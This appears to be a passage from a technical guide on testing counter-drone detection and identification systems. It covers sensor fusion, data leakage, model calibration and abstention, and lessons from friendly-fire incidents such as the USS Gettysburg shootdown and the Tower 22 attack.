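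In the same experiment, combining the cameras raised the share of drone frames that the system recognized to 95%, from 89% with the thermal camera alone and 85% with the colour camera alone. But the share of drone-free frames that it correctly called empty fell to 69%, from 89% and 94% respectively. This design treats a camera's failure to detect anything as missing information rather than as evidence that the sky is empty, so that camera cannot overrule a mistaken detection by the other.

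That is a sensible way to raise a warning but a poor way to confirm a target. For confirmation, a site might require both cameras to detect the drone, but both did so in only about 72–79% of the test frames. Using several frames in a row would give the system more chances to get a detection from both cameras, but it would take longer. An evaluator should ask for separate results for the warning rule and the firing rule, since one fusion setting is unlikely to suit both.

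*Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between fusing sensors' raw data, features that software extracts from the data, and each sensor's finished decision. Raw data retain the most information but also the most noise. Fusing finished decisions helps with testing because the evaluator can see what each sensor concluded and count the errors that sensors share.

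### How many products use more than one sensor

The COURAGEOUS project, which developed a standard test method, collected information on 260 counter-drone systems and had enough detail to analyse 144. According to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, 53% of these used a single sensing technology, mostly radio-frequency monitoring or radar. Another 9% used two technologies, 15% used three and 23% used four or more.

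| Technology | Share of the 144 systems |
|---|---|
| Radio-frequency monitoring | 64% |
| Radar | 55% |
| Ordinary cameras | 47% |
| Thermal cameras | 35% |
| Microphones | 10% |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | 4% |
| Simple infrared sensors | 2% |

The survey counted products, not installations, so it does not show that half of all protected sites rely on one sensor. A site can buy a radar from one company and a camera from another, but it then has to make them exchange data, and incompatible formats often make this difficult.

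In March 2026, the US Department of War and the UK Ministry of Defence signed a declaration of intent to establish common data standards for counter-drone equipment. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026), an article on the US Army's website, lists better sensor fusion as one of the aims. JIATF 401, which led the work, planned to admit only compliant systems to its marketplace, where agencies buy counter-drone equipment. The US Secretary of the Army said the effort would extend to five more countries within weeks, and that up to 25 countries could be buying from the marketplace by summer.

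A shared format should make it easier to replace a weak sensor or add a second one, but it does not make either sensor more accurate or their errors independent. The evaluator still has to test each combination that a site's operators intend to use.

### Keeping training data out of the test

Recognition models learn from labeled examples, and developers test them on examples held back from training. The test is misleading if the held-back examples are near-copies of the training data, a problem called data leakage. This happens easily with drone data because developers often cut one long recording into many short segments, then shuffle them before splitting them into training and test sets. Segments from the same flight share background noise, equipment and weather, so a model can score well by recognizing the recording rather than the drone.

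Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, compared two ways of splitting DroneRF, a public collection of drone radio signals, into training and test data. The software had to tell two drone models apart. It scored 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when segments of the recordings were shuffled before the split. When Shulman kept whole recordings out of the training data, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve.

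DroneRF has only four independent recordings of each of these two drones. Shulman uses a result from geometry to explain why that is too few. Suppose a developer describes each recording with d numbers, such as its signal strength in different frequency bands. If there are fewer than about d recordings in total, a simple straight-line rule can almost always separate them by label, even if the labels were assigned at random. DroneRF has eight recordings of the two drones, and Shulman assumes about 20 numbers for each, so a high score on shuffled segments proves very little.

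In a simulation where the best achievable accuracy was about 65%, scores from shuffled testing approached 100% as the differences between recordings grew, while scores on unseen recordings fell toward 50%, or chance. More short segments from the same flights would not have solved the problem.

The error is smaller for some tasks. Shulman used sound to determine only whether a drone was present, with data from 257 recording sessions. At a 5% false alarm rate, a simple model's detection rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5% after the data were properly separated, so it missed about twice as many drones as the original test suggested. A neural network's detection rate fell by only about one percentage point.

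Drone-free clips from the same speaker or original recording also need to be kept together, as Shulman did, because a model can memorize those too. Shulman's drone-free sounds were mostly speech and everyday noises, which Shulman acknowledges are easier to reject than engines and vehicles near a real site.

Per-clip error rates can also make a detector look better than it is. The neural network detected 93.8% of drone clips at a 1% false-alarm rate, with each clip lasting one second. At that rate, a system that judged every second separately would produce about 36 false alarms an hour, far more than the handful a day that is usually acceptable for a security sensor. The evaluator should convert per-clip false-alarm rates into false alarms per day before comparing them with a requirement.

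Shulman recommends reporting the score from shuffled segments, the score from unseen recordings, and the number of independent recordings in each class. A buyer can ask for all three. If the supplier cannot say which recording each segment came from, the buyer cannot rule out leakage between the training and test data.

### Testing on unfamiliar drones and harmless objects

Separating recordings does not help if every recording shows the same few drones. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that radio-frequency recognition methods typically assume that the training data include every type of drone. Such a model has to give an unfamiliar drone one of the labels from its training data.

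The alternative is open-set recognition, which *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines as labeling the known types correctly and everything else as "unknown". Developers test this by leaving whole types out of the training data and including them in the test data.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, tested classification models on simulated radar data. Spinning rotors leave a pattern in the radar signal, known as micro-Doppler. The models were trained on three kinds of drone and a bird, and the test also included a racing drone and a six-rotor drone that were not in the training data.

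The models labeled 78–91% of the familiar objects correctly, depending on how the researchers had expanded the training data, but were close to chance at detecting an unfamiliar drone. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar object a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance is 0.5, and the models scored between 0.45 and 0.56. When only the racing drone was left out of training, the researchers' preferred method labeled 94% of familiar objects correctly but had an AUROC of 0.25, so it tended to rate the racing drone as more familiar than the drones it was trained on.

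Kulhandjian and Aslanyan emphasize instead that their method could tell the two unfamiliar drones apart. That may help analysts later, but a system in use has to detect that an object is unfamiliar before this ability is useful.

How much an error matters depends on the label. If the model labels an unfamiliar quadcopter as a different quadcopter, it still correctly identifies the object as a drone. If it labels the quadcopter as a bird, the crew may miss an attack, and if it labels an unfamiliar bird as a drone, the crew may waste a shot or endanger people. Test reports should therefore show which wrong labels the model gave to each type of object.

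The harmless objects in the test set should be as varied as the drones. They should include several kinds of birds, alone and in flocks, as well as balloons, kites and crewed aircraft far enough away to look small. Balloons belong in the set because one has already been fired on near El Paso. Crewed aircraft matter most because mistaking one for a drone can kill people.

An average can also hide poor recognition of a particular drone. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports that a radar model recognized 87% of small-drone samples overall. With a clear line of sight, the rate for individual drones ranged from 60% to 97%. About 19% of the samples that the model labeled as drones were something else, and that share would be higher at a site where drones are rarer than in the test.

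### Testing in other weather and at other sites

Developers of driverless cars use the term operational design domain for the range of conditions in which a system has to work reliably. For a drone detector, it includes the weather, season, background and viewing distance. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026), a review of public collections of drone images, found that the real photographs almost never show rain, falling snow or fog. Some collections that list rain or snow mostly show overcast skies or snow on the ground.

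Researchers used a game engine to produce 55,187 artificial images of cities in different seasons and weather. Each scene keeps the same drone, position and camera angle while the weather changes, so testers can attribute a change in a model's score to the weather. This is very hard to do with real flights. But the images leave out some effects, such as water on the lens, so a model that does well on them still needs trials in real rain.

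Changing the site or the camera can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as bad weather does. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained the same detector on different collections of thermal images and tested every version on all of them. On one large collection, 3% of the detector's drone detections were wrong when it had been trained on images from that collection, compared with up to 76% when it had been trained on others.

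The detectors also missed many drones. Even the best version tested missed more than 40% of the drones in that collection, and its miss rate was that low partly because it reported many more false detections. These results are for single frames at a fixed confidence setting, so a tracker that combines frames might recover some of the missed drones. Training data made more difference than the model's size or design, which suggests that a buyer should ask about the data before the software version.

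One comparison used two cameras that had filmed the same flights. A detector trained on images from the InfraTec camera worked almost as well with the FLIR camera as one trained on FLIR images. When a detector trained on FLIR images was used with the InfraTec camera, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. If a site replaces its camera, the old test results may no longer apply, even if nothing else has changed.

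Results also varied with the background. The main detector missed 12% of drones over water and 64% in front of buildings, although buildings appeared in 43% of its training images. It also repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones. For the depot's evaluator, this error is more serious than missing drones, and it would not show up in an overall accuracy score.

*Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone research, gives another example of how much the test set matters. One type of camera-based detector scored 0.970 on a collection of drone videos but 0.498 on a collection designed to test telling drones from birds. The higher score is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform at a site with many birds.

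Models can also respond to features unrelated to the object. Letters and numbers that the camera had added to the thermal images sometimes caused false detections. Lenhard and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to use this text as a clue because it appeared in the training images. The software may behave differently with a camera that displays no text.

Misleading inputs may be accidental, as these were, or deliberate. An independent team should prepare examples of both kinds that the developers have not seen, keep the details restricted, and record whether the model gives a confident wrong answer or reports the object as unknown. Reporting it as unknown is much safer, provided the rest of the system then withholds fire.

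### Checking the model's confidence

A model usually outputs a confidence with each label. It is well calibrated if, among tracks labeled with 90% confidence, about 90% of the labels are correct. The firing thresholds in the previous section are meaningful only if the model is well calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the results into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share it got right, and averages the differences:

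ECE = sum over all groups of (number in group / total number) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 900 tracks and is correct on 95% of them, but assigns 60% confidence to another 100 tracks and is correct on only 30%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, which is low even though the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the doubtful tracks. The evaluator should therefore check each confidence group separately, especially the group near the firing threshold.

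To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the tracks above a threshold are errors, a tester needs about 300 independent tracks above that threshold with no errors. Three hundred segments from one flight would not be enough, because they are not independent.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell whether a drone is present. In the paired-camera test by Suttorp and colleagues, a drone was present in roughly 73 frames for every frame without one. A program that always reported a 98.6% chance of a drone, whatever the image, would have had almost perfect calibration. The fused system's calibration was also worse in the hardest thermal scenes, where the drone was about as warm as its background. Its ECE was at least 0.141 in those scenes, compared with 0.057 overall.

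Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes the reported confidences but not their order, so it cannot help separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In one experiment by Golovchits and colleagues, the correction pushed every confidence to about 50%. The expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.87 to 0.39, but the system tracked drones exactly as before.

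### Letting the model abstain

A model can be designed to abstain, returning "unknown" when its confidence is below a threshold set by the developer. The evaluator then needs to know how often the model abstains, as well as how often its other answers are wrong. At the depot, an abstention should block the shot while another sensor or a person checks the target. If the model abstains on most tracks, the crew will run out of time to deal with them.

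A threshold that works on one set of data may fail on another. *VX-One* (2026) tested abstention on two collections of computer-network traffic, using kinds of attack the models had not seen before. On one collection, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 cut false attributions from 55% to under 1%, but the model then abstained 97% of the time. On the other, it abstained in only about 18% of cases even at 0.99, and labeled most of the unfamiliar attacks as normal activity with high confidence. *VX-One* concludes that a stricter threshold will not fix a confidently wrong model, which needs recalibration on data from the place where it will be used.

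The same thing can happen with any model that outputs a confidence score, although these data were not from drones. Some drone systems have an abstention feature that never operates. Suttorp and colleagues designed theirs to withhold a detection when the combined uncertainty was too high. The lowest limit they tried was 0.05, but the uncertainty for the main fusion methods never exceeded 0.046 on the frames where the limit could have applied, so the feature never blocked a detection by those methods. A buyer could learn this from a log of how often the feature blocked a detection, but not from the design.

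### What evidential deep learning added

Ordinary models report similar confidence whether they have seen many examples like the present one or none. Evidential deep learning tries to separate these cases. The model produces an amount of evidence for each class, and the software adds 1 to each amount and calls the total S. With K classes:

probability of a class = (evidence for that class + 1) / S

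uncertainty = K / S

If a model has two classes, "drone" and "not drone", 18 units of evidence for "drone" and none against give a probability of 95% and an uncertainty of 0.1. With 9 units for each class, the evidence conflicts and the probability falls to 50%, but the uncertainty is still 0.1 because the total amount of evidence is the same. With no evidence, the probability is also 50%, but the uncertainty is 1. If the uncertainty score worked reliably, a crew could use it to tell a confusing object from an unfamiliar one.

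Golovchits and colleagues tested the idea in September 2026 on three public benchmarks. They changed one component at a time and retrained the ordinary systems to make the comparison fair.

The AntiUAV600 benchmark tests how well a system follows a drone in thermal video. Evidential training slightly lowered the system's accuracy score, from 0.572 to 0.562. The system also wrongly marked a drone in 290 of the 1,735 frames that had none, compared with 80 for the ordinarily trained version. The researchers then tried to remove false detections by rejecting those with high uncertainty, but this removed one false detection and 17 correct ones.

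The TRIDENT benchmark tests drone detection using video, sound and radio signals. In tests with artificial noise added to the video and sound, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 92.4% to 97.2%. The researchers calculated the uncertainty by clip because the 1,320 test segments came from only 33 clips. They found that the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 11 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

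Dempster–Shafer combination did not do noticeably better than simple averaging on TRIDENT (97.5% against 97.2%). One of the ordinary fusion methods had three sensors connected but had learned to give all its weight to video. It was right every time on clean data, but its accuracy fell to 61% when the video was noisy. This is a good reason to degrade each sensor in turn during testing.

When the researchers added noise to all three sensors, the Dempster–Shafer version classified more than 99% of the segments as drones. This failure is dangerous in a system that may lead to a shot. An accuracy figure alone, about 64% here, might not reveal that nearly all the errors were false reports of drones.

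The third benchmark, MM-UAV, tests how well systems track small drones with colour and thermal cameras. The evidential versions that combined the cameras' separate decisions scored about 56 on the tracking measure, while the ordinary system scored 64 on the colour images. This experiment was also the most direct test of whether the uncertainty could warn a crew about mistakes.

Among confident detections, there is no sign that the uncertainty signal separated errors from correct detections better than the ordinary detection score did. The chance that a wrong detection had higher uncertainty than a correct one was 0.82, while the equivalent figure for the detection score was 0.87. The ranges of statistical error overlap, so the uncertainty signal may not be worse. Its figure over all detections was higher, at 0.96–0.97, but 85% of those detections were errors, and most of the errors already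 had very low scores, so any reasonable method would have ranked them correctly.

Confident detections are the ones a crew might fire on, so an evaluator should ask how well a warning signal works among those, using data from the intended site, and disregard a figure that includes thousands of easy rejections. On the present evidence, a supplier who offers evidential uncertainty as a safeguard needs to provide more proof than one who uses it only to improve classification.

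### Preventing misleading accuracy claims

A developer can also make a model look better than it is by choosing favourable data or adjusting the measurements. Janssens and Middeldorp call this probability hacking, after the statistical practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. They use the term for unintentional cases too, such as the start-up that trained its network only on fixed-wing drones.

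They argue that the commander cannot check the model's work during an attack, because the army uses machine learning to handle more data than a person can, and faster. The commander's trust therefore has to depend on how the developer built and tested the model. A contract that only demands a certain accuracy gives the developer a reason to tamper with the test, and the tampering may be impossible to discover afterwards. If the system later fails, a court may blame the commander for an error made during development.

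Besides registering the research design in advance, they propose a four-step method built around scenarios:

1. Identify a task that existing equipment cannot do well, and explain why machine learning might do it better.
2. Describe a situation in which the system would have to perform that task, including the threat, weather, landscape, people involved and legal basis for using force.
3. Have engineers, lawyers and operational staff work through the scenario together and derive requirements from it.
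4. Check those requirements and write them into procurement rules, standards and policies.

For the depot, the second step might be to describe a small quadcopter approaching low over a wet field at dusk, with gulls nearby and a light aircraft in the distance. The third step could then be to require training and test data that include all of these, and a record of where the data came from. This is more useful than an accuracy target alone because the tester knows what to measure.

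Janssens and Middeldorp apply the method only to cases they invented, so they have not yet shown that it can prevent a real failure. They also go too far in saying that a commander must be able to trust the results blindly. A second sensor, an abstention rule and a human check exist because even an honestly tested model will make mistakes.

Disclosure also works better when the buyer can check it. The buyer can keep a sealed set of recordings from its own site, made on separate days with drones and harmless objects the developer has never seen. It then runs the finished model on them once. If the developer sees the results and adjusts the model, the buyer needs a new sealed set, because the old one has been used in training.

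## Telling hostile drones from friendly and civilian aircraft

After the depot's software correctly labels the approaching object a quadcopter, the crew still has to work out whether it belongs to an attacker, the depot's own guards, the police, a surveyor or a hobbyist. Government agencies sometimes fail to recognize each other's drones. For example, the US military shot down a border-agency drone near Fort Hancock, Texas.

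To tell a hostile drone from a friendly or civilian aircraft, the crew needs evidence such as a coded reply, a broadcast, a flight plan or the way the aircraft is flying. Most of this evidence can show that an aircraft is friendly or civilian, but very little can show that it is hostile. Crews are therefore tempted to call an aircraft hostile because they couldn't show that it was friendly or civilian. This kind of reasoning contributed to the loss of an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

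### Replies and broadcasts from the aircraft

When a crew sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a transponder (an automatic radio responder) on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. The crew's display then links the reply to a track. The current Western military version of IFF, Mode 5, is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft carries friendly equipment with up-to-date codes.

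An aircraft may fail to reply because it is hostile or civilian, or because it is friendly but its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes. The crew's equipment may also be at fault. Few small drones carry a military transponder, so the depot's crew would learn almost nothing from a quadcopter's failure to reply.

How much silence proves depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If hostile aircraft never reply, the rule is:

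odds that a silent track is hostile = odds before the query / share of friendly aircraft that show no reply

Suppose there is one hostile track for every 20 friendly ones (an invented figure).

| State of the IFF system | Friendly aircraft showing no reply | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Working well | 1% | 83% |
| Failing intermittently | 30% | 14% |
| Not working, or friendly aircraft carry no transponder | 100% | 5% |

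A crew that does not know its IFF has failed will interpret the lack of a reply using the top row when the bottom row applies, so its confidence will be unfounded.

Civil transponders answer air traffic control radar with a code and usually an altitude. Many aircraft also broadcast their identity and satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. American rules bar most small drones from using ADS-B, so a broadcast that matches the radar track is good evidence of a crewed aircraft and a strong reason to hold fire. But the broadcast is not encrypted or authenticated, so it is weaker evidence than a Mode 5 reply. The lack of a signal does not rule out a crewed aircraft, because some gliders, balloons and older light aircraft have no transponder, and much low-altitude airspace does not require one.

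Remote ID is a similar broadcast for drones. In the United States, most drones that need registration must transmit an identifying number, their position and speed, and the location of the operator or the takeoff point. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so its range is short. It can help the depot's guards find the operator and ask what the drone is doing, which may make firing unnecessary. But the guards can't tell from the number what the operator intends, and a registered owner can still fly dangerously.

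A drone that is not broadcasting Remote ID may be harmless, and may belong to the site being protected. The American rule exempts recreational drones under 250 grams and does not cover military ones, and some owners ignore the rule or have faulty equipment.

### Identification by rule

When an aircraft does not identify itself, a crew can compare its track with the airspace plan, which may include flights filed by operators and corridors that commanders have reserved for friendly aircraft at set heights and times. The crew treats anything inside a corridor as friendly and anything outside it as suspect. The US Army calls this procedural identification, as distinct from positive identification.

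A rule that treats aircraft as friendly if they follow a planned corridor and schedule is quick to apply and works for drones with no transponder. It fails when a friendly pilot strays, returns late or never received the plan. It can also mistake a hostile drone for a friendly one if the drone happens to fly through the corridor.

Suppose the depot's guards make 20 drone flights a day and 2% of them drift out of the corridor. That is 146 stray friendly flights a year. If the depot also faces one attack a year, and the attacker always flies outside the corridor, then only one in 147 drones outside it is hostile. It is reasonable to label such a drone "suspect" so that somebody looks more closely, but software that treated "suspect" as "hostile" would wrongly classify 146 friendly flights a year as attacks.

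An illegal flight is also weak evidence of an attack, since very few of the illegal drones the FBI detected at the 2026 World Cup could have belonged to attackers.

### Behaviour and appearance

A drone's behaviour can provide evidence of hostility that identification replies and flight plans cannot. A drone that drops a munition is hostile by any standard, but by then the attack has begun. Earlier signs, such as a steady course toward a site's fuel tanks, are more ambiguous, because a lost hobbyist or a guard bringing a drone back to the site may fly the same course.

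Crews can also misread an aircraft's behaviour. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot describes how fighter crews check a target before firing. The crew first queries the other aircraft's transponder and, if it gets no friendly reply, moves in to identify the aircraft by eye. The pilot says that even a switched-off transponder doesn't justify firing, because the aircraft must also show hostile intent, and merely flying does not. This rule is a good safeguard for crewed aircraft, but it is harder to apply to a one-way attack drone, which may do nothing but fly until it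 hits its target.

Visual identification is not conclusive either. In April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down while an American radar aircraft was on duty over the region. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office. Even a perfect view of a small drone may identify only its model. Markings or a visible munition would help, but a camera can rarely show them at the range where the crew has to decide.

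### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the American guided-missile cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships there with drones and cruise missiles. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to Business Insider.

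The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025. A short official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (crew members speaking up firmly when something looks wrong) and poor cohesion across the group. The summary does not mention equipment, so an evaluator who read only that would miss the equipment faults that the full report describes at length.

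#### The known faults

The IFF system had been failing on and off during the deployment. Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the display sometimes showed out-of-date replies or did not show Mode 5 replies. At other times, the IFF data did not match the tracks in the network that ships and aircraft use to share radar data. When this matching fails, a jet can reply correctly and still appear on the display without an identity.

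The ship could also recognize friendly jets through Link 16, a military data network. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article on the naval blog Station HYPO, explains that every aircraft on the network automatically transmits its position and identity. But Link 16 had also been dropping out for weeks. On the evening of the shootdown it was down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but the investigators still counted a problem with its position messages among the ship's deficiencies. A crew could easily have thought of IFF and Link 16 as two safeguards when neither was dependable.

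Radar coverage was poor too. The cruiser had reduced its coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

#### From "unknown" to "cruise missile"

Because the electronic evidence was so weak, the crew depended on knowing which friendly aircraft were still in the air. That was difficult because Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The air wing's air defence plan did not reach every unit. When the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain was surprised and called superiors to voice concern.

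While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the ship's combat information center, the room where the crew tracks aircraft and controls the weapons. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. They wrongly tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

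Labeling the jets "unknown" would have been safe if the crew had kept treating them as unknown, but the strike group had been under attack for hours. It had just shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, along with distractions on watch. The crew trusted both systems and thought every friendly jet was aboard, so when an object that neither system identified as friendly flew toward the ships, they took it for another missile. Patriot units had also mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles in 2003.

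#### The warnings

The two launches were at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC), which is why some accounts date the incident to 21 December. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a hostile missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. An immediate order might not have stopped the second missile, because the launches were so close together. But the delay left every other friendly aircraft near the ship at risk, including the third one the crew had targeted.

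Several checks could have broken this sequence. The table matches each error with the check that should have caught it.

| Error | Check that should have caught it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The ship relied on unreliable IFF and Link 16 | Fault reports to commanders, with limits on operations until repair | Crews did not pass the faults up properly, and the strike group left them largely unaddressed |
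| The new watch trusted the IFF display | Handover briefing that covers equipment status | The new operators did not learn of the malfunction |
| The crew thought all friendly jets had landed | Count of aircraft still airborne, confirmed with the carrier | Planning was incomplete, tasks changed and some messages went unacknowledged |
| The crew took "unknown" tracks for missiles | Confirmation from an independent source | The ship's radar coverage had only just returned and the E-2D's radar had problems |
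| The captain decided to fire | Challenge from the rest of the team | The team could not help the captain regain an accurate picture |
| The danger continued after the warnings | Immediate cease-fire order | The battle watch captain gave none for almost five minutes |

The investigators held the captain responsible, but added that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. The admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa also admitted failing to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

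The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. Navy officers told reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on Gettysburg and many other American warships. They also described 15 new training initiatives, and the investigation's overseer recommended sending the report to dozens of units. Because the Navy redacted many of the conclusions, outsiders cannot judge whether these measures cover every row of the table. Better software would help with the problem in the first row, but it would not prevent a crew from miscounting its own aircraft.

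### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026 Kuwait, a close ally of the United States, shot down three American fighters during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American military command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences hit the jets while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking, that all six crew members ejected safely, and that the cause was under investigation. The public still has no official explanation. The list of losses in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relied on CENTCOM's March statement and gave no cause.

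People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and no longer favoured the theory that a missile was fired from the ground. It was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF on. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video, probably genuine but unconfirmed, that shows the two types of aircraft close together in a bright blue sky.

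If those accounts are right, the case differs sharply from Gettysburg. The cruiser's crew was working from displays at night, while the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see the target and made the same mistake three times. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to The War Zone that a ground controller might have led the pilot to mistake the target for an enemy, but considered even that barely plausible. Nobody can yet say which check failed, if any, so evaluators should not cite the incident as an IFF failure. It is still a reason to include allied crews in identification trials, since they will share airspace in a war.

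An F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 may be a third case. The US military is investigating whether friendly fire brought it down, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*. Hostile fire and mechanical failure also remain possible. An unnamed American official, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), said near misses from friendly fire are common in the strait. The official said aircraft defending ships have to fly close to incoming drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what".

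### The drone that nobody assessed at Tower 22

The opposite error is failing to fire on a hostile drone. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

The day after the drone strike in Jordan, officials told reporters that the crew had mistaken the attacking drone for an American surveillance drone returning to the base, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. These findings were preliminary, and the Army's later investigation reached a different conclusion.

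The Washington Post (2025) obtained the investigation report, although the Army had withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the crew in the operations center was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the American drone and kept the surveillance camera on it as it landed. The explosion came at 5:35. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens and recalled only two objects, which they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter.

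On this account, the friendly drone mainly distracted the crew, who overlooked the hostile drone rather than mistaking it for an American one. A better IFF system might have helped little, because the crew was not looking at the track. A more relevant safeguard would have been an alert that stayed on the screen until somebody had assessed the object, or a second person assigned to watch for other arrivals during each landing.

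Several other things made a mistake more likely. The radars could not classify objects as drones, and the night crew was exhausted. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. Afterwards the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, sent more leaders and increased training.

Tower 22 had only electronic defences against drones, because the regional command had turned down its request for a system that could shoot them down. The most useful response in those four minutes may have been an order to take cover, which nobody gave. That order needs far less proof than a shot. By the rule for setting thresholds, if a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless alarm, the crew should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. With an unassessed object heading for the base 90 minutes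 after an intelligence warning of a drone attack, the chance was easily higher than that. A site also has to consider that too many alarms would teach people to ignore them.

A counter-drone system can identify a drone only after detecting it, so an evaluator should check that the sensors detected the drone before treating a missed attack as an identification failure. At Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026, the sensors did not detect the drone. No alarm sounded before the impact, according to the Army review described in the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

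### Testing identification

A trial in which every drone is hostile cannot show whether a crew can tell hostile drones from other aircraft, because a crew that calls everything hostile will get a perfect score. Testers need to mix in friendly and neutral aircraft and keep the crew from knowing which is which. At the depot, the mix might include the guards' own drones, a hobby drone with Remote ID, another without it, and a light aircraft passing at a distance. Some friendly drones should stray from their corridor or return late. In some runs, a hostile drone should appear while a friendly one is landing, as happened at Tower 22.

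Testers should let the crew answer "unknown" and record what the crew does next. The results should show how often the crew gives each answer for each true identity, with separate figures for friendly aircraft that reply and those that do not.

A low overall error rate can mask a high one for friendly aircraft that don't reply to identification queries. Suppose a trial includes 300 friendly tracks, 285 of them from aircraft that reply correctly, and the crew calls three of the 15 silent ones hostile. The overall error rate is 1%, but the rate for silent friendly aircraft is 20%. Fifteen tracks are also too few to show that a crew is safe. Even if the crew misidentified none of them, its true error rate for silent friendly aircraft could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Feeding simulated tracks into the real displays is probably the only affordable way to test enough of these cases.

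Testers should also make IFF fail, with the weapons disabled and without telling the crew. Switching the system off completely is the easiest test but the least realistic. The Gettysburg faults came and went, so testers should also delay replies, hide some of them and detach others from their tracks. One run should include a change of watch soon after the fault begins. Testers should measure how long the crew takes to notice the fault, whether it tells the next watch and other units, and how it labels tracks with no IFF reply in the meantime. They should also have someone call out that the crew is firing on a friend, and time how long it takes from that call until the crew can no longer launch.

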